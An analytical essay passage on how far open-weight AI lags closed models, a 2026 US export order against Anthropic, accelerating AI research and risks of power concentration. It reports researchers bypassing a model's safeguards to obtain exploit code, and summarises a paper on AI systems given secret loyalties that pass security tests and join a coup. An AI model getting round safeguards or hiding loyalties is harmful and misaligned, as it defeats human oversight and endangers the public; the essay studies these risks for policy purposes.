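The price of nearly matching an older model can fall much faster. In September, less than three months after Fable 5 came out, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed an open-weight model that scored two points lower on a widely used index and cost 30% as much. But list prices can mislead, because one model may use many more tokens than another for the same job.

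### How far behind are published weights?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag always grows between releases and then drops suddenly, so its size depends on the day chosen.

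Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the data, and counts the closed model as significantly better only if the open one scores higher less than 5% of the time. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if the open model had needed a strictly higher score.

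Raschka's figures don't allow for noise, so they are more comparable to Epoch's six-month estimate than to its four-month one. The lag may have shortened since the spring, but the two estimates use different tests, and the December estimate came soon after a strong open release.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight with secret questions.

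| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Best open model, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best American open model, 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Secret tests | 8–10 months |

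The difference between results on public and secret tests suggests that some developers of open models tune them to do well on the public questions. For unfamiliar work, the lag is therefore probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can finish half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla also estimates that the length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them do tasks that are longer by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model can do a twelve-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours.

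Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the small number of models is weak evidence for that projection, and on Epoch's general measure the lag has grown slightly from its 2023–25 average of three months.

### Training a rival

Far fewer organisations can train a leading model than can run one. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and says open models are in "perpetual catch-up".

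Followers seem to need much less computing power than leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, and Epoch estimates that its training took about eleven times as many calculations. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

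One reason strong AI spreads may be that methods improve. Another is distillation, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as sending a model a massive number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. A company that relies on distillation needs somebody else to build a better model first, so distillation may help it stay close behind the leader but not overtake.

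The supply of computing power is concentrated too. Nvidia designs the largest share of advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the chips' finest features. Capital is also concentrated. Kahn reported that investors had valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion by June. A newcomer would have to persuade investors to pay for chips and data centres before it had a comparable product.

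### Models that few people can use

The public lag doesn't include the time between when a company finishes a model and when it starts selling it. Anthropic and outside testers spent weeks trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so Anthropic's staff had the model at least weeks before the public did. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores he used earlier with private models.

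Even after release, some customers get more access than others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

The US government has joined the early users. Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily let officials test a model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

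### The order of 12 June

By then the government had used a much stronger power against Anthropic. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

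Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners living in America, and many businesses had built the models into software that their foreign employees used. So the company shut both models off for everyone.

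Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software weaknesses, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), administration officials said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

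Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing special. When it tested other models, even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

Officials still had some reason to worry. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". But this is a better argument for testing the bypass quickly than for a worldwide ban on foreigners, especially if weaker models still on sale could do the same thing.

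### Was it an export?

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Customers never received the weights, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

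The government's best answer is probably that someone can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules let companies release finished software to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct much of the original code from it.

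Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict people from every country, including American allies. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had tested them all by one standard, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access, according to Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler, the export-control official, later told a House committee that the government assesses frontier models itself and that other departments did not need to review this kind of letter, S&P Global reported.

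Some observers suspected revenge, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its release that month, so Anthropic was not their only concern. But they never took an OpenAI model away from people already using it.

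### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The organisations were American bodies that run or defend critical infrastructure, and he kept the right to change the list at any time. They were a little like printers with a royal privilege.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Those requests then go to an older model.

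The government gave back access but kept a good deal of control over it. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that nobody defined what would count as a breach, and that Anthropic has no right to a hearing or an appeal.

### What an order cannot take back

LeCun compared the directive to a ban on printing presses, but Lutnick only had to write to one company. A sixteenth-century king could not have stopped every press in his country in one evening, because his officers would have had to find each one.

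Lutnick would have had much less success with published weights. On 4 November, less than five months after the order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score than Fable 5. He could have forbidden American companies to use it, but he could not have deleted copies in other countries. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning Chinese open-weight models in the summer and decided against it.

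Published weights therefore protect users from a sudden loss of access, but for the same reason they can make a dangerous ability permanent. Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could create working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. If a closed model could do this, its owner could add a safeguard the same day. Z.ai can't add one to copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, so software makers have to send out their fixes faster.

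The difference is smaller for people who cannot run the model themselves. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they need 1.1 terabytes of memory, more than thirty times what a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card has. Most people would have to use such a model through a company with a data centre, and that company could cut them off. But they could move to another host with the same model, perhaps in another country, whereas Fable 5's customers could not get it from anybody else.

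### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In July 2026, two groups in the AI industry published demands that seemed opposed. On the 24th, a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of open-weight models. Four days later, employees of frontier companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that drew more than 1,300 signatures. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development.

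By September, people were arguing about who would gain from such a slowdown. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported that critics feared it would consolidate the leading companies' power just as others were trying to catch up. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) added that a system managed with the government's help could make the few frontier companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. The London stationers had a similar arrangement and used it against their competitors.

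A freeze that stopped every company where it was would preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as it lasted. If it stopped only companies at the frontier, competitors could catch up, and with a lag of three to seven months they might do so fairly soon. But they would probably slow down as they got close, particularly if they had been learning from the leaders' models.

The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. If it stopped only the release of new models, the leading companies could keep improving theirs in private. Rivals would seem to be catching up, judging by the released models, while actually falling further behind. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see how companies used their computing power, and they couldn't inspect a company in a country outside the agreement.

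Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the leaders' advantage may grow without one. If AI soon does most AI research, the company with the best model will improve it fastest, and followers will need more than a few months to catch up. In that case, a slowdown that is strictest on the leaders could spread power more evenly than a race would. But a freeze that treated everyone alike would still hurt the companies just behind the leaders, and supporters need to explain how the rules would avoid that.

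### Computers shrank, but AI systems keep growing

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares AI with the computer, which spread beyond its first owners. In the 1960s, computers were large and expensive, came from companies such as IBM, and were associated with the military by many people on the political left. A group of Californian hobbyists thought that small, cheap computers could free people from large institutions, and their work led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

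In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak writes that AI systems, by contrast, are getting bigger and moving into larger data centres, because developers make them more intelligent by using ever more computing power, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford these systems might capture all the economic value the systems create. He worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", but he argues that governments and other institutions can still choose differently, and that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

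His contrast holds for the best systems but less well for any fixed level of ability. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Governments and companies kept building bigger computers after personal ones arrived, but a small machine was good enough for letters and accounts. Small AI models could spread power in the same way if most of AI's value comes from ordinary tasks. They would spread it much less if most of the value comes from tasks that only the newest model can do, such as finding a weakness in a competitor's software before anyone else does.

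### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) reduces this uncertainty to two questions: how interchangeable AI models will become, and how much it will cost to build a competitive one. Together, the answers give four scenarios.

| | Cheap to build a competitive model | Expensive to build a competitive model |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many companies catch up, and the value moves to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell much the same product, and the value goes to infrastructure |
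| **Models differ** | Specialized Frontiers: companies with their own data lead in particular fields | Big AI: each generation costs more, and a few companies earn large profits |

According to Gahntz, only the Big AI scenario would justify the enormous valuations of the leading AI companies. But all four scenarios carry a risk of excessive concentration somewhere, and suppliers of chips and computing power do well in every one. He therefore recommends policies that would help in most scenarios, such as making it easier for customers to switch cloud providers and using government purchases to support alternatives.

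The evidence from late 2026 fits Brent Crude AI best, though not perfectly. Open models follow closely and cost less, and competition forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in some subscriptions, which suggests that models are becoming interchangeable. Training a leading model remains extremely expensive. But open models lag further behind in cybersecurity and on secret tests, which suggests that the best models still offer something the others do not, as they would in Big AI. If Brent Crude AI is closer to the truth, people worried about early control should pay less attention to who has the best model and more to who owns the data centres.

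## Would a head start in AI last longer than a head start in printing?

Published AI models trail the best ones on sale by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test, while printing took fifty years to reach one in nine historic European cities. A head start in AI is therefore much shorter. But it may be worth more while it lasts, because AI improves so quickly that a company a few months behind can have a much worse product.

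### What a lag is worth

A simple model shows how speed and lag combine, though its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the leader's capability multiplies by *G* every year and followers copy it *L* years later. After *t* years, the leader has reached *G*^*t* times its starting level and the followers have reached *G*^(*t* − *L*), so the leader is ahead by a factor of *G*^*L*.

If *G* is 4 and the lag is half a year, followers are behind by a factor of 2. If progress becomes twice as fast, so that the leader gains in six months what used to take a year, *G* rises to 16 and the same lag leaves followers behind by a factor of 4. They would have to halve their lag to three months to bring the factor back to 2.

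A *G* of 4 is realistic for at least one measure of AI. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, which is growth by a factor of about 4.5 a year. But a model that can do tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as useful, and nobody has a unit for measuring general capability.

Printing technique hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. A compositor from Renaissance Venice would have recognised most of the tools in a London shop of 1780. *G* was therefore close to 1, and so was *G*^*L*, even with a lag of decades. Book prices fell by about 1.7% a year until the early seventeenth century, after Dittmar's adjustments, but competition explains some of that. Even if better technique explained all of it, a printer using fifty-year-old methods would have been only about as far behind as an AI company with a lag of seven months.

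A city that wanted its first press in 1550 could hire a trained printer who brought the current technique with him, so few printers had to use old methods. The city had lost the years it went without a press. Late adopters faced a real gap in technique only when the machines began to improve, as in 1814, when *The Times* of London started using a steam press that printed about four times as many sheets an hour as a hand press.

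The model treats the lag as fixed, but AI may also help followers copy. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, the lag halves when growth doubles, and the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2. But followers can usually copy only what they can see. If the leader uses a new model privately for two months before releasing it, a six-month lag becomes eight months. With *G* at 16, that raises the factor from 4 to more than 6.

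The model also leaves out how people use a lead. Customers who want help writing letters may not pay extra for an AI system twice as good, whereas an attacker looking for a weakness in a bank's software may need to find it only a day before the bank does. The benefits of a lead can also continue after others catch up in technology. Cities with early presses kept their lead in population long after other cities could print equally well, perhaps because merchants and scholars had already settled there.

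### Is AI progress getting faster?

The best evidence comes from METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free.

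METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

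The table applies METR's results to the lag model, starting from a *G* of 4. It assumes that each extra point on the index multiplies capability by the same amount, which nobody has shown.

| Speed of progress compared with before | How METR got the figure | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No speed-up, for comparison | 2.0 times | 6 months |
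| 1.1 | Lowest result from other ways of analysing the data | 2.1 times | 5.5 months |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 2.6 times | 4.3 months |
| 1.9 | Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 3.7 times | 3.2 months |
| 2.9 | Highest result from other ways of analysing the data | 7.5 times | 2.1 months |

The range is wide enough to support almost any view of how much a lead is worth. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

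Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative because it said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Early printers kept the recipe for type metal secret for a similar reason. If Anthropic is right about the value of what it removed, its lead depends partly on knowledge that a few departing employees could take with them, as Gutenberg's apprentices did.

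According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that the company had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. People who judge a lead by the products on sale may therefore notice it late.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave a less dramatic account of its own work, reporting no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, though one new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

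A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because AI could then be doing a lot of the work while progress only keeps its old pace. But an executive promoting rapid releases has reasons to make the technology sound impressive, so the October figures are probably the better evidence.

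Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but it is less certain that the whole industry's has. If one company speeds up and its competitors don't, the competitors fall behind faster than the lag model implies, because the model assumes they can copy everything after a fixed delay.

### A technology that helps build its successor

A printing press could print a manual on making presses, but people still had to read it and build them. AI can write the code for a new model, run experiments and check the results. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

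Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's help alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

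Such a large change after one report is a reason to be cautious about the new forecast as well as the old one. Mowshowitz notes that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The people who follow this work most closely were wrong by a lot, and they could be wrong in the other direction next time.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of progress, which is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's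 July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the formal threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

For a leader, whether the acceleration compounds matters far more than how large it is now. Suppose the leader's capability first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. A follower six months behind starts out at half the leader's level. After two years, with the lag still at six months, the leader is almost nine times ahead. With these invented numbers, capability would become infinite after thirty months, so the pattern would have to break before then. Cotra's own article includes a similar extrapolation that reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) within a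 year, and she calls it "naive".

The obvious limit is computing power, because a thousand AI researchers can propose more experiments than a company has chips to run. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. If chips turn out to be the limit, a follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better AI.

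Followers can also use AI to do research. Anyone who can rent a leading model can ask it to help build a competing one, unless the owner forbids this or makes the answers worse. But the leader can use its unreleased models and run them on a much larger scale. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference in computing power at "like 10,000x", clearly a loose figure. Overall, AI's ability to help build its successor favours the leader, and the advantage grows the longer the leader keeps its best model to itself.

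### Cheaper computing helps leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a gap in AI ability can persist as prices fall. Cheaper chips and better training methods lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so more organisations can afford it (the "access effect"). But each organisation, including the richest, can also do more with the same budget (the "performance effect").

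Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost halves every year. Three years later, a company can train an equally good one for $125 million, which many more companies can afford. But a company that still spends $1 billion and a university that still spends $10 million each get eight times as much effective computing power as before, so the company keeps its hundredfold advantage. If the company doubles its budget each year and the university's stays the same, the advantage grows to eight hundredfold.

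Printing had a large access effect and little performance effect. Cheaper books let craftsmen own what only bishops had owned before, but a bishop could use his savings only to buy more books, not a much better Bible. AI would become more like printing if extra computing power stopped improving results much, or if most people's needs had a limit, as when a translation is already perfect. Competitors in war, finance or software security have no such limit, because each wants to outdo the others.

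The performance effect can help everybody else, because the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous ability first and can warn others before it becomes cheap. Pilz and colleagues therefore want these companies to test their models and share what they find, while governments prepare defences for the time when many people have the same ability. If the leading company says nothing, the public will still get the ability later, but without a defence against it.

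Unlike a book, a large AI model costs money every time somebody uses it. This favours whoever owns data centres, even after the model's weights become public. It helps the company that developed the model less, since that company may have to rent computers from a competitor.

### What happens when a model can be taken back

An AI company's head start is more valuable than a printer's because the company can cut off its customers. People who have rebuilt their work around a model would lose a lot without it, so they may accept higher prices or new conditions.

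It also makes the head start less secure, because a government can order the company to use that ability, as Anthropic found in June. Customers can also make themselves less dependent on the leader by keeping a second supplier, or an open model they can run themselves, though these alternatives are slightly worse.

The power to withdraw a model therefore helps governments with authority over the leading companies more than it helps the companies. This authority resembles the English Crown's power over the Stationers, except that the Crown could not take back books people had already bought.

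### Ruling without supporters

People who gained power through printing still depended on other people. The pope needed clergy to sell his printed indulgences. The Levellers could fill London with petitions, but the army's commanders controlled the soldiers. The main difference between AI and a press is that AI can do such jobs itself.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to persuade them. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail too, because AI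 could do the strikers' work.

A company's chief executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then build it into the one after that. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Since many copies can come from one model, a single hidden flaw could affect a whole workforce, whereas a conspirator in a human army has to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them may reveal the plot.

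Early control matters most directly when a few people have exclusive access to the strongest AI. They could use it to plan, persuade and attack while everyone else had something weaker. Even a short lead would be enough if its holders used it to gain something that rivals could not take away by catching up, such as command of the army.

So the importance of the lag depends on how long it takes to turn a lead into lasting power. The Nazis reversed the political effect of German radio in five weeks, but they had already taken over the government. A company with excellent software but no soldiers would probably need much longer. It might break into a government's computers within days, but making robots and weapons requires factories, and officials, suppliers and foreign intelligence services would have many chances to notice. Whether a six-month lead is enough depends on how much of the work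 requires building things.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier models with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Sharing a powerful model with several parties is a compromise between publishing it and leaving it with one company. The parties could watch and resist each other, and the model's abilities would not be available to every criminal. This works only if the parties are independent, and London's leading printers showed how easily a small group with official privileges can develop a shared interest in keeping others out.

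### Putting numbers on the risk

In November 2026, Forethought, the research organisation that had earlier published the paper on coups, released estimates of how likely such outcomes are. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. It is therefore not an overall forecast. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of meeting both conditions would get 11 or 12% from this source. The alignment assumption also matters because a leader could not use AI to seize power if the AI did not obey.

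Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocratic state pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The June order is evidence for that last point, since one official's letter was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its models. But the same power makes an alliance between a government and an AI company more dangerous, because a government strong enough to restrain every AI company is also a very valuable partner for one of them. Giving officials control of the leading models would reduce one of these risks and perhaps increase another, and so would leaving the models with private companies.

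The author describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, so the difference between 23% and 15% means very little. The ranking of the routes is more useful because it follows from reasons that other people can examine. It also agrees with the history of broadcasting, in which the worst abuses came from people who controlled both a government and a medium, and who usually hadn't been the first to use that medium.

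### Slow adoption as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect all this to take much longer. They compare AI with electricity and the Internet, and distinguish three stages that move at different speeds: inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. In fields where mistakes are serious, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators have to be satisfied.

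Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* also point out that a high test score shows that a method works, but not that a product built on it is useful. Factories likewise gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings around them, which took decades.

If this is right, a lead of a few months gives almost no advantage in most of the economy. A hospital that needs five years to approve and introduce an AI system will hardly care which company was ahead at the start, because by the time the hospital is ready, several suppliers will have something better than today's best model. The lag model would still describe the gap between the companies correctly, but the leading company would not gain power from that lead.

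*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, argues that their conclusion does not follow. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Slow early adoption is consistent with both views. Printing's effects also looked modest in its first decades, but the Reformation began 67 years after Gutenberg's first press.

The leader doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its technology. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, and an intelligence agency can use one just as quickly to break into foreign computers. The obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow hospitals, courts and banks much more than a small organisation that already knows how to use the system and has no customers to reassure.

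Slow adoption may help an attacker who has a head start in AI. If banks take a year to start using AI that can find weaknesses in their software, they are behind the attacker by that year plus the time the model took to reach them. Caution about new technology protects people from its mistakes but also delays their access to the defences it provides.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that one company will quickly take over the economy. It is weaker against the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, but it still has some force, because armies are cautious buyers and a coup that depended on fully autonomous soldiers could not happen until someone had adopted them. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between countries could make armies rush adoption.

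### Would wide use help if people were no longer needed?

All these arguments assume that wide use would undo early control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that wide use would be enough, even if no one had a head start. They argue that governments and companies have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Each employer and official would face pressure to replace people with cheaper AI, and those who refused would lose to competitors who did not.

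Step 4 of the early-control argument would then fail in a new way. Princes stayed in charge after printing became common, but printing also increased the demand for people who could read, write and calculate. Dittmar found that skilled workers' wages rose relative to those of unskilled workers. A technology that replaced such skilled people could weaken most people even if everyone had it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. All the feedback loops in their account make matters worse, he argues, whereas people in real societies also organise, strike, legislate and fight over new technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. He also expects some countries to adopt AI much faster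 than others, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a crisis before it arrives.

That expectation could shorten a leader's advantage if rivals or the public acted early to stop it, or lengthen it if a frightened government protected one company. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but resistance can fail. The German peasants who revolted in 1525 had printed demands, a large following and landlords who needed their labour, and they were still defeated. Opponents of AI would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed them.
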